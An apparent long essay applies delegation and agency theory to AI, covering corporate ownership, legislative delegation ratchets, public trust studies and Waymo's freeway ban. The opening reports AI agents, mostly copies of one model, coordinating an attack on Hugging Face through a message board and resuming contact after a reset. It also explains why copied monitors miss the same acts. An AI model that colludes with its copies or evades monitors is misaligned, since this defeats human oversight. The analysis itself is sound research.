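About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Models of hierarchies usually treat the supervisor and the worker as separate parties with their own interests and mistakes, but this may not be true when both are copies of the same AI model.

In some ways, copies should make a chain more reliable. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Less garbling raises the value of a in Williamson's formula. Copies are also more likely to succeed or fail together, which helps when every link has to work, as in the earlier scheme that needed ten agents to comply.

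The effect is reversed for monitors, because only one of them has to notice a problem. Independent monitors seldom all miss the same act. But if the monitors are copies that always make the same judgement, they all miss the same acts, so extra copies add nothing.

Copies also change how large a failure can be. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack. On average, 12 join, whether or not they are copies. If they decide independently, the chance that even 50 join is practically zero. If they always decide alike, there is a 1% chance that all 1,200 join. A principal who tested agents one at a time would find the same 1% chance in both cases, so she would learn very little about the danger of an attack that needs hundreds of participants to do serious harm. Hanson himself listed easy coordination between agents as one of the things that make agency problems harder.

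Comparing agents also becomes less useful. A sales manager can find a lazy employee by comparing him with colleagues who face the same market. If the team consists of copies of one AI model that all cut the same corners, they all look normal.

The July incident doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from the agents being copies of one another. Communication clearly mattered, since participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed a breakthrough on the message board. Some of the agents ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so identical copies weren't necessary, although both models came from OpenAI. One researcher also said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. Nobody has run the same test with agents from several developers.

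Still, copies that help one another without payment break an assumption in Tirole's model. In the model, the principal prevents collusion by paying the supervisor more than the worker can offer. If the supervisor helps the worker for nothing, the principal has no bribe to outbid. An economist could add a term for how much the supervisor cares about the worker, and the principal would then need to offer a larger reward, but no reward would work on a supervisor that wants nothing the principal can give.

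It may be simpler to treat closely cooperating copies as a single agent. On this view, a company that believes it has one supervisor and 100 workers has one agent inspecting its own work, and agency theory predicts that the inspections will achieve little. The theory's conclusions still hold, but the company has applied them to the wrong number of agents. OpenAI's agents fall somewhere between a single agent and many separate ones, since they sometimes quarrelled, vetoed one another's plans or refused to join in.

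Replacing an AI agent may also solve less than dismissing an employee, because the new agent may behave like the old one. A company that sacks a dishonest supervisor can expect the next one to be a different person. OpenAI's agents had already used a message board in June, and on 6 July the company switched to a fresh system, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within 24 hours the new agents were communicating again.

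## Separation of ownership and control in companies

Economists have studied delegation longest in companies, where shareholders delegate to a board of directors and the board delegates to managers. In the largest companies, most shareholders lost day-to-day control about a century ago, and few shareholders today could name a director. They have still done well. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton estimated in *Triumph of the Optimists* (2002) that American shares returned 6.7% a year above inflation over the twentieth century. This is probably the best precedent for the hope that people could hand the economy to AI systems and live comfortably on the proceeds.

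### What Berle and Means found

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Most of their figures came from an article Means had published a year earlier. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) divided what people call ownership into having an interest in a business and having power over it. A child who inherits a company has the interest, while her guardian has the power. Means thought large companies had separated the two in much the same way.

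He defined control as the actual power to choose the board of directors. He then sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth in 1929, into five types:

1. Private ownership, where a small group held about 80% of the shares or more. Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company.
2. Majority control, where a group held between half and 80%.
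3. Control through a legal device, which gave somebody most of the votes for a small investment.
4. Minority control, where somebody held roughly 20% or more and could attract enough other votes to win elections.
5. Management control, where no shareholder had a large enough stake to dominate.

The main legal device was a pyramid of companies. If a person owns just over half of one company, and that company owns just over half of another, the person controls the second company with little more than a quarter of its capital. A third layer reduces this to about an eighth. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railways with more than $2 billion in assets, for an investment of less than $20 million.

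Means classified 44% of the companies, with 58% of the wealth, as controlled by management. Another 21% were controlled through a legal device. Owners with at least half of the shares controlled only 11% of the companies, which held 6% of the wealth.

The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case, in which the largest shareholder had 0.34% of the shares and the top 20 together had 2.7%. A small shareholder in such a company could attend the annual meeting, where his vote counted for almost nothing, not vote at all, or sign a proxy, a form giving his vote to a committee. The managers appointed the committee, so in effect they chose their own successors. Means found only one close parallel, the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

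Owners sometimes revolted. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. When the chairman refused, Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the other shareholders and won the 1929 election of directors with the votes of 59% of the shares. Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have done it. Shareholders also removed the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom critics accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

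### Disputes about the evidence

Means admitted that many of his classifications were "careful guesses". He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspapers and "street knowledge" for many others. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 companies clearly passed the test for management control. The others were doubtful cases or companies whose main shareholder was another company under management control.

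Their survey of later research shows that the share of companies without a controlling owner depends heavily on how control is defined. Robert Larner counted a 10% stake as control and found that 85% of the 200 largest non-financial companies had no controlling owner in 1963. Philip Burch looked for families with a 5% stake and a board seat, and classed only 41% of 300 large industrial companies as probably under management control in 1965. In the mid-1990s, 61% of the 500 largest public companies had no shareholder with a stake of at least 10%, and 86% had none with at least 20%.

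The results depend on company size as well as the cut-off, because smaller companies tend to have more concentrated ownership. Edward Herman used a 5% cut-off and still found managers in control of 83% of the 200 largest companies in 1974. Clifford Holderness took a random sample of 375 listed companies and found a shareholder with at least 5% in 96% of them. Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control never separated completely, but that the typical very large company has no dominant owner.

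These disputes affect what we can conclude from the precedent, because passive owners may owe part of their prosperity to active owners in the same companies. A family with a fifth of the shares has both the power and a good reason to watch the managers, and the small shareholders benefit without doing anything.

### Large shareholders who seldom intervene

Shares have since become concentrated again, mostly in the hands of institutions. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held 18% of American shares in 1970 and 47% in 2008, according to Cheffins and Bank. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the three largest managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies.

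Votes on this scale could restore the owners' control, but owners have little incentive to use them. Suppose a better board would add $1 billion to the value of a $100 billion company. An investor with $10,000 in its shares would gain $100. If her vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the election, it is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she sensibly doesn't read the documents. Lawyers call this rational apathy. An index fund with 8% of the shares would gain $80 million for its clients, but at a fee of 0.05% its manager would earn only $40,000 more a year. Rival funds that hold the same shares would benefit without paying for any research. Bebchuk and Hirst make this argument in detail.

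A congressional report in 1968 found that in nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of 49 banks held at least 5% of the shares on behalf of trust customers. Cheffins and Bank report that the banks generally sold their shares when a company disappointed them instead of challenging its managers, although some writers had concluded that bankers now ran American industry. Customers could have sued a bank that used their shares for its own purposes, and a bank that bought shares to gain control risked lower returns than its rivals.

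Regulators now accept that large shareholders may choose to be passive. In December 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that investment advisers don't have to vote the shares of clients with passive strategies. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* cites an estimate that about 3% of company meetings would have too few votes to be valid if index funds stayed away. Advisers can also use mirror voting, casting a fund's votes in the same proportions as everyone else's.

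Mirror voting, in which funds vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, can give a large minority shareholder control of a company. Suppose index funds hold 25% of a company, its founder holds 40%, and other shareholders hold 35%. If the funds decide for themselves how to vote, the founder needs somebody else's support to win. If they mirror the other shareholders, the founder always wins, because 40% is a majority of the 75% held outside the funds.

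Funds can instead let their own investors choose how their shares are voted. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion had joined Vanguard's programme by July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. But measured by assets, 38% chose to follow the company's board and 28% chose the fund's own policy. Investors with about two-thirds of the money therefore still left the decision to the board or the fund.

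Companies are also trying to collect the votes of shareholders who don't vote. About 30% of individual investors vote, compared with 77% of institutions, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*. SEC staff have cleared programmes at Exxon Mobil, Tesla and Goldman Sachs that let small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Suppose individuals own 30% of a company, institutions own the rest, and both vote at those rates. If 60% of the institutional votes and 30% of the individual votes support a proposal that the board opposes, it passes with 56%. If standing instructions then add half of the unused individual votes to the board's side, support drops to 48% and the proposal fails.

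This is close to the proxy committee that Means described, although Goldman's shareholders can still change their vote on any proposal. The activist investor James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided", and SEC staff have since confirmed that companies needn't offer any other standing instruction. Hunter reports little use of such programmes during the 2026 voting season.

Some owners still object. Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, although the number of proposals fell from 951 to 789 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

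### Why owners kept most of the returns

Several safeguards make it difficult for managers to take most of the profits for themselves, even when owners seldom vote and managers choose their own successors. Each safeguard depends on someone competent outside the management and someone who enforces the rules.

| Safeguard | Who must be competent | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Accountants who measure the profit | Courts that make companies treat equal shares equally |
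| Separate approval by a board | Directors who can tell good proposals from bad ones | Shareholders who elect the directors |
| Takeovers | Bidders who can recognise a badly run company | Courts that make the old managers hand over control |
| Managers' careers | Boards that judge a manager's record | Employers who refuse to hire managers who failed |
| Disclosure | Auditors and analysts | Regulators and prosecutors |
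| Duties to shareholders | Judges who can recognise a conflict of interest | Governments that carry out judgments |

Of shareholders' rights, the claim on profits requires the least action from them. Shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Managers can keep that money in the company, but if they pay a dividend, every share of the same class gets the same amount. A manager with 0.1% of the shares receives a tenth of a cent from each dollar of dividends. To get much more, he has to raise his pay or make private deals with the company, which other people may notice.

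Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen explained the role of boards in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argued that an organisation whose decision-makers bear little of the financial loss from bad decisions needs to separate approval and monitoring from the other two steps. In a company, managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves and monitors them. Fama and Jensen expected outside directors, who often run other companies, to do this honestly because they have a reputation for good judgement to protect.

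Henry Manne described takeovers as another check on managers in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). Suppose a company is worth $7 billion under its present managers but would be worth $10 billion under good ones. A bidder can offer $8 billion, replace the managers and gain $2 billion before costs. If a bid costs $1 billion in fees and financing, managers who waste less than that are safe even if the bidder pays no more than the current price. Takeovers therefore limit the loss without eliminating it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1980 that this check may be weak, because each small shareholder would rather keep his shares and benefit from the new managers than sell to the bidder. Companies have also adopted defences that make bids more expensive.

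Fama argued in 1980 that a manager's career disciplines him too, since future employers look at how his last company performed. They can do this only if the accounts are honest, which is one reason for disclosure rules. From 1935, American companies had to report the shareholdings of directors, officers and anyone with 10% or more. Within three years, the economist Robert Gordon used the filings to recheck 155 of Berle and Means's companies. He found that directors, officers and 10% holders together held only 18% of the shares on average, which supported Berle and Means's thesis without relying on informal knowledge of who owned what.

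Courts mostly avoid judging whether a business decision was wise. Under the American business judgment rule, they ask whether the directors informed themselves and whether they had a conflict of interest. A judge who couldn't run an oil company can still recognise that the company's chairman sold it his own land at twice the market price.

These safeguards have failed badly at times. Enron's auditors approved its accounts, and most analysts were still recommending its shares weeks before it went bankrupt in 2001. Cheffins and Bank mention the losses at Lehman Brothers, AIG and other financial companies in 2008. But most shareholders held shares in many companies, so they lost only part of their savings.

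### The same safeguards with AI in the roles

An owner's legal claim on profits would survive almost any change in who runs the company, because the owner doesn't need to understand the business to hold it. However, the claim relies on an honest profit figure, and therefore on whoever audits the accounts.

AI analysts could make disclosure more useful, since they can read every filing from every company. But if AI systems from two or three developers replaced all the investors, journalists, auditors and analysts who now examine companies, a false account that convinced one system would be more likely to convince the rest. At Enron, investors who had bet against the shares and a few journalists became suspicious, while the auditors and most analysts did not. These groups had different incentives and ways of thinking.

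Boards face the same difficulty. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human, so people will keep the formal authority to approve decisions. But directors may still rely on AI to assess what the managers' AI proposes. If both are copies of the same model, one agent carries out all four steps that Fama and Jensen separated, and so approves its own proposals. A board could reduce this risk by using another developer's system or paying for occasional human reviews.

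A takeover bidder has to believe that somebody else would run the company better. If every large company relied on similar AI managers with similar faults, none would look badly run by comparison, and nobody would bid. An AI manager also has no career to protect. Its supplier does have a reputation to protect, and a supplier with thousands of corporate customers has more to lose than any single executive. But the supplier's concern for its reputation helps only if customers can discover the fault and switch to another supplier.

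Takeovers that protect owners' returns might also reduce human oversight. Suppose the $10 billion company requires people to approve every important decision, and this reduces its value by 15%, or $1.5 billion. A bidder who would abolish the approvals could pay the $1 billion cost of a bid and still profit. Shareholders would gain from the sale, but people would lose some of their remaining influence over the company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to remove human oversight. A takeover could remove it even in a company whose managers resisted that pressure.

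Courts would find self-dealing harder to recognise in an AI manager. It might favour its developer's products because of its training, as with Lee's shadow principals, rather than sell its own land to the company. A judge would then need evidence about the training, and probably an expert to interpret it.

### AI systems that help to vote shares

Asset managers have already brought AI into one of these roles. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which has more than $7 trillion of clients' money according to Fortune (2026), replaced ISS and Glass Lewis with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. ISS and Glass Lewis are the two dominant proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. Proxy IQ handles all aspects of voting at US companies, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell,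 Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says it analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

People therefore still have to accept the AI's recommendation before it becomes a vote. Whether they have real authority depends on how often they look into a recommendation before accepting it. If each meeting has ten items and each item takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all would take 2,500 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. A company of JPMorgan's size could easily afford that, even with most meetings crowded into the spring.

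The AI is also replacing a process that was already nearly automatic. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, said in a speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that many investment advisers had made a proxy adviser's recommendations their default, and overriding a default takes effort. Daly asked whether clients were benefiting from an investment adviser's expertise if its voting record on unusual questions was nearly identical to the proxy adviser's standard policy. Comparing portfolio managers' votes with an AI's recommendations would likewise show whether the managers are merely approving them.

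Daly was enthusiastic about AI agents that could compare hundreds of company documents with an adviser's stated values, "pretty much, for free", as long as people reviewed the output. Costs that low could weaken the case for rational apathy. The investor whose vote is worth a tenth of a cent won't spend an evening on it, but she might let her own AI system read the documents and vote for her. Companies would then have owners who vote on every question, perhaps for the first time since their shares became widely held. But the AI system would be another agent, and she would have no more reason to check its votes than she once had for casting her own.

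For now, American regulators hold a person or a company responsible at each step. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in December 2026 that advisers remain responsible for votes even when they rely on outside advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). The Labor Department has said that proxy advisers may also owe duties to members of pension plans, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOL Guidance Creates New ERISA Risks for Proxy Advisory Arrangements* (2026) explains. The SEC also expects an adviser that votes to investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. An adviser that never examined its AI's recommendations would have trouble meeting that standard if the SEC investigated.

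### Whether people could prosper as passive owners

On an optimistic reading, shareholders show that people can lose control of an economy and still do well from it. Most of them couldn't run the companies they own, don't vote and never meet the managers, yet they have received a good return for generations. This fits Hanson's picture of comfortable retirees rather than a future in which people can't afford food.

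Shareholders' returns show that losing day-to-day control isn't enough by itself to impoverish a principal, so anyone who expects AI to impoverish people has to explain how the shareholders' case was different. The returns don't show what control was worth, since nobody knows what the same owners would have earned if they had kept it.

Owners were probably protected by people outside the company. Judges, regulators, journalists and rival bidders didn't work for the managers and were roughly as capable as they were. A guardian, for example, has good reason to look after a child's company if a court can remove him. When this protection disappeared, shareholders in Russian companies after the revolution of 1917 and in Chinese companies after 1949 lost everything, whether or not their managers had served them well. The American returns come from a country where the state enforced shareholders'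 claims throughout the century, so they don't show what would happen if enforcement weakened as fewer people took part in it.

Most people also depend much more on wages than on shares. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of all household-owned shares, while the poorer half hold only about 1%. Consider a worker who earns $60,000 a year and has $20,000 in an index fund that returns 5%. If AI takes over her job and doubles the return on her fund, her income falls from $61,000 to $2,000, even if every safeguard for shareholders works perfectly.

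Governments could give everyone a claim of this kind. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the legislature had to approve the money each year. A company can cut its dividend too, but its shareholders still own the business that keeps the money, and they can sell their shares. Alaskans can't sell their place in the fund, so their main protection is their vote.

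Even the shareholders' claim may be less secure than their record suggests. Near the end of their 1932 book, Berle and Means argued that shareholders who had given up control and responsibility had weakened their case for having companies run only for their benefit, and that the community could demand that companies serve society as a whole. The community then meant workers, customers and citizens, many of whom had no shares. If people became the passive owners of an economy run by AI systems, somebody could use the same argument against human owners in general, and the owners' position would depend on who had the power to decide whether the argument was right.

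## Whether political delegation theory predicts a ratchet or a retreat

Unlike shareholders, citizens can't sell their stake, so they depend more on their government's ability to take back work it has delegated. Political scientists have studied delegation mainly in legislatures, which hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do. In the simplest model, the legislature retreats by narrowing or revoking the delegation once the agency's aims drift too far from its own. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on a ratchet, in which delegation grows and nobody takes it back even when it works badly.

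### The spatial model

Suppose a legislature has to decide how strict a safety rule should be. The best level depends on technical facts that it doesn't know, and its loss is the square of the distance between the outcome it gets and the one it wants. If it decides alone, it can only choose the level that is right on average. Its expected loss is then the variance of the unknown facts, s, which measures its uncertainty. An agency knows the facts and can produce exactly the outcome it wants, but that outcome lies a distance d from the legislature's. Delegating therefore costs the legislature d², and it delegates when

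d² < s.

The principal gains s − d² from delegating to an agency whose aims are a distance d from its own, so a closer agency is always better. If s is 4, the principal delegates to any agency less than 2 away. It gains 3 from an agency at a distance of 1 and 1.75 from one at a distance of 1.5. This illustrates the ally principle, which holds that, all else equal, principals delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences. Gersen and Vermeule call it an axiom of institutional design in *Delegating to Enemies* (2012).

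The principle applies to how much discretion an agent gets as well as to who gets the job. The director in the earlier example let her manager buy any machine up to size 80 when he wanted machines 10 units larger than she did. By the same calculation, she would lower the limit to 60 if he wanted them 20 units larger, and would give him no choice if he wanted them 50 units larger.

The same inequality also predicts retreat. If the agency's aims move from a distance of 1 to 2.5, the legislature's yearly loss is 6.25 if it delegates and 4 if it decides alone, so it takes the work back. Past delegation doesn't affect this decision, because a legislature that has delegated for fifty years faces the same comparison as one that never has.

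Delegation can still grow for a long time in this model. If the subject becomes more complicated and s rises from 4 to 9, the legislature will accept an agency up to 3 away. Growth in delegation is therefore weak evidence of a ratchet. Better evidence would be a principal who keeps delegating to an agent she would no longer choose if starting afresh.

### When an ally is the wrong choice

The ally principle holds only if the agents are otherwise alike. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, complained that few models had gone beyond the standard assumptions. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, they found that the principle can fail when agents differ in capacity or don't know everything. Suppose a legislature's loss is the square of its distance from the agent plus the uncertainty that remains. It loses 3.5 with an ally at a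 distance of 1 who leaves uncertainty of 2.5, but only 2.25 with a fully informed agency at a distance of 1.5. If AI systems know much more than officials do, a government may be right to choose an AI system whose aims are further from its own.

Jo drops the assumption that an agency has a single set of aims. In her model, a subordinate drafts a policy and the agency's head can change it, but doing so takes effort. Suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0, the civil servants want 3, and the head will accept any draft within 1 of the head's own preferred outcome. The civil servants will draft something exactly 1 above that preferred outcome. If the head shares the legislature's aims, the outcome is 1. The legislature does better to appoint a head who wants −1, since the outcome is then 0. If an AI system writes the drafts, Jo's model suggests choosing an overseer who is somewhat more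 sceptical of the system than the principal is.

Drafts that are hard to correct have a more worrying effect. If changing a draft lowers the head's utility by 9, she will accept anything up to 3 away from what she wants, so every head whose aims lie between 0 and 6 will leave a draft at 3 unchanged. Voters could replace one such head with another and see no change in policy. Jo thinks this may help explain why some agencies' policies stay so stable while their political leaders change.

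### Evidence that principals retreat

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested the spatial model on the US Congress. When government is divided, meaning the president's party doesn't control both chambers, the executive's aims are probably further from those of Congress. Jo reports that Epstein and O'Halloran studied summaries of important acts passed after the Second World War and found less delegation under divided government. Members of Congress were also less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party.

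Later results are mixed. Craig Volden studied an American welfare programme from 1935 to 1996 and found no connection between divided government and how much the states delegated. Jo points out that all these tests are indirect, because nobody has a good measure of what agencies want.

The tests also measure delegation in new laws rather than work Congress had already delegated. Suppose a Congress that agrees with the president creates ten new delegations and a Congress that disagrees creates six, while each ends two old ones. The second Congress delegates less, as the ally principle predicts, but the total still rises by four.

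A legislature that seems to ignore its agencies may still be controlling them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work, with "fire alarms", which are rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain. They argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because the people harmed by a bad decision find it at their own expense, and politicians get the credit for fixing it. If Congress holds no hearings for months, it may be because nobody has complained.

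Supervising AI through complaints also takes little effort, but it works only if the people affected know that something has gone wrong. A taxpayer who receives an absurd bill will complain, but an applicant whom a ranking system placed eleventh instead of ninth probably won't find out.

Governments do close agencies, though researchers disagree about how often. Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. David Lewis (2002) followed agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% had gone by 1997, with changes of political control among the main causes. Kaufman began with agencies that had often survived for decades, whereas Lewis followed new ones, and many organisations close early. Neither count shows how often Congress took back a closed agency's work, and Kaufman noticed that another part of government often took it over.

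### How a ratchet arises

The simple model assumes that the legislature could decide alone just as well after years of delegation as before. Suppose instead that its own specialists leave once the agency does the work, and its uncertainty rises from 4 to 7. Taking the work back also adds a loss of 1 from hiring new staff and disruption. Revoking the delegation now brings a total loss of 7 + 1 = 8, so the legislature does it only when d² is above 8, or d above 2.83.

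| Distance between their aims | If the legislature has never delegated | If it has already delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | It delegates | It keeps delegating |
| Between 2 and 2.83 | It keeps the work | It keeps delegating |
| Above 2.83 | It keeps the work | It takes the work back |

The ratchet applies when the agency's distance from the legislature is between 2 and 2.83. If an agency drifts from a distance of 1 to 2.5, the legislature's annual loss is 6.25, compared with 4 if it had never delegated. The legislature regrets delegating but is still right to continue, because taking the power back would lead to a larger loss.

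The principal may also have been right to delegate in the first place. At a distance of 1, the agency saved it 3 a year, or 15 over five years. After the drift, the principal loses 2.25 a year, so it would take more than six and a half years to wipe out those savings. The ratchet harms a principal who didn't foresee the drift, or who no longer has the earlier benefits when the losses begin.

Whether the ratchet holds depends on how far ahead the principal looks. Suppose the legislature could rebuild its expertise in three years. If it took the work back, it would lose 1 in making the switch, then 7 a year for three years and 4 a year after that. If it left the work with the agency, it would lose 6.25 a year. Taking the work back would leave the legislature worse off over four years (a total loss of 26 against 25) but better off over five (30 against 31.25). Politicians who face an election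 in two years would leave the work with the agency.

In *The Path to European Integration* (1996), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained how national governments lost some control over the European institutions they had created. Governments had short time horizons, policies had unexpected effects, and new governments inherited commitments they wouldn't have made. Once a gap opened between what governments wanted and what they got, it was hard to close. The institutions resisted, companies and citizens had adapted to the rules, and changing a treaty required every member state's consent.

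Equal pay is one of his examples. The founding treaty of 1957 included a clause on equal pay for men and women, largely to satisfy France, and governments mostly ignored it for years. The European Court of Justice later made it enforceable, and in 1990 it ruled that some occupational pensions counted as pay. Governments worried about the cost, so they added a protocol to their next treaty that limited claims for earlier years of work but left the principle of equal pay in place.

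Britain went much further and left the European Union in 2020. It needed more than three years of negotiation after its referendum, but the treaties allowed a member to leave without the others' consent, whereas reforming the arrangement from inside required every member to agree.

Vetoes produce a ratchet even when nobody has lost any expertise. Congress has given American presidents many emergency powers, and it originally kept the right to cancel an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of cancellation, called a legislative veto, was unconstitutional. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority required to override him. Congress could delegate the power with ordinary majorities because the president was willing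 to sign the law, but it needed two-thirds of each chamber to take the power back from a president who objected.

### Competent agents are hard to control

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl (2020) describe a further difficulty they call the competence-control dilemma. A government needs intermediaries with skills or resources that it lacks, but these also let the intermediaries resist, and strict controls may prevent them from doing the job well. *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (2024) treats the dilemma as inherent in governing through others.

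In the spatial model, the more an agent knows, the further its aims can drift from the legislature's before dismissing it is worthwhile. For example, a weak agency whose aims are 0.5 away from the legislature's, and which leaves half of the original uncertainty, gives the legislature a loss of 0.25 from the distance plus 2 from the uncertainty, or 2.25. A strong agency that removes all the uncertainty, but whose aims are 1.5 away, produces the same loss. At first, the legislature has no reason to prefer either. After it has lost its own expertise, it would dismiss the weak agency at a distance of 2.45 but keep the strong one up to 2.83.

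Rost argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their powers. An extremely capable AI might understand its principal far better than the principal understood it. Abbott and colleagues were writing about human intermediaries, who usually want some independence. An AI system might not want any, but that would reduce only its own resistance to control. Its users would still depend on its competence, and its supplier might resist for its own reasons.

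### How the British public reacts to dependency

Wuttke and colleagues expect AI in government to follow a pattern they call "failure by success". Early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI, and the loss of human expertise becomes obvious only later. They tested how the public might respond in a preregistered experiment.

The study recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read short texts about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail. Some texts described officials doing the work, and others described a helpful AI system. The rest described the same AI but added one of three warnings: that the state would come to depend on it, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning would be hard to understand.

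The helpful AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The warnings increased that sense much more. It averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.43 when the text warned of dependency, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations. The other two warnings had similar effects, and all three reduced trust below its level for human officials. Depending on the warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

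The experiment suggests public support for a retreat, but it has important gaps. None of the texts warned about human officials, who can also be hard to challenge or replace, so it isn't clear how much of the reaction was to AI in particular. Participants answered immediately after reading, and the warnings told them about a problem they might not notice for themselves. The warning about dependency also described a state that had already lost much of its ability to do the work. A government in that position might decide, as the legislature does at a distance of 2.5, that the losses from meeting public demand for less AI would be too great.

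### Whether people push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, such as strikes, protests, hostile voters or conflict between groups with opposing interests. He thinks the scenarios treat people as onlookers, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance.

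Jedlička's historical examples give mixed support. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, didn't stop the machines. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won contractual limits on its use. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

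The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance but expect it to weaken once AI does the work of police officers and of anyone who might strike. The screenwriters had power because the studios couldn't yet make films without them. But this argument concerns a late stage of the process and doesn't explain why people would fail to resist earlier, while employers and governments still need them.

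Jedlička also describes forces that would push the other way. Workers, suppliers and investors who depend on AI companies could become a bloc of "AI loyalists" who defend AI's spread. Early technical choices can also become hard to undo, as the choice of railway track width did. He therefore predicts several possible paths, which differ between countries and include some reversals, but he doesn't say how likely each path is.

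### California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides

California provides a recent case of retreat. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused these rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and it resumed the rides later that year.

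On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order didn't apply.

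The retreat was quick but limited. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, and the company kept testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. It can return to freeways if it shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Rides had also resumed after the May pause, following changes to the cars. Delegation that expands, shrinks after a failure and then expands again doesn't fit a simple ratchet, though it could still grow over time.

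A retreat isn't always good for the principal either. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure holds on freeways and Waymo's passengers switch to ordinary taxis, the ban could lead to more injuries. The DMV could reasonably answer that an average is weak evidence of how the cars will behave around road workers, who never chose to take the risk.

This retreat was easy because other road users could see the mistakes, millions of Californians could still drive, and the DMV could change the permit without anyone else's vote. A ban would be much harder to impose in a state where most adults had never learned to drive.

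### How much autonomy people give AI agents

The most detailed figures on everyday delegation to AI come from Anthropic, which sells the product it studied. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes software. By default, users have to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

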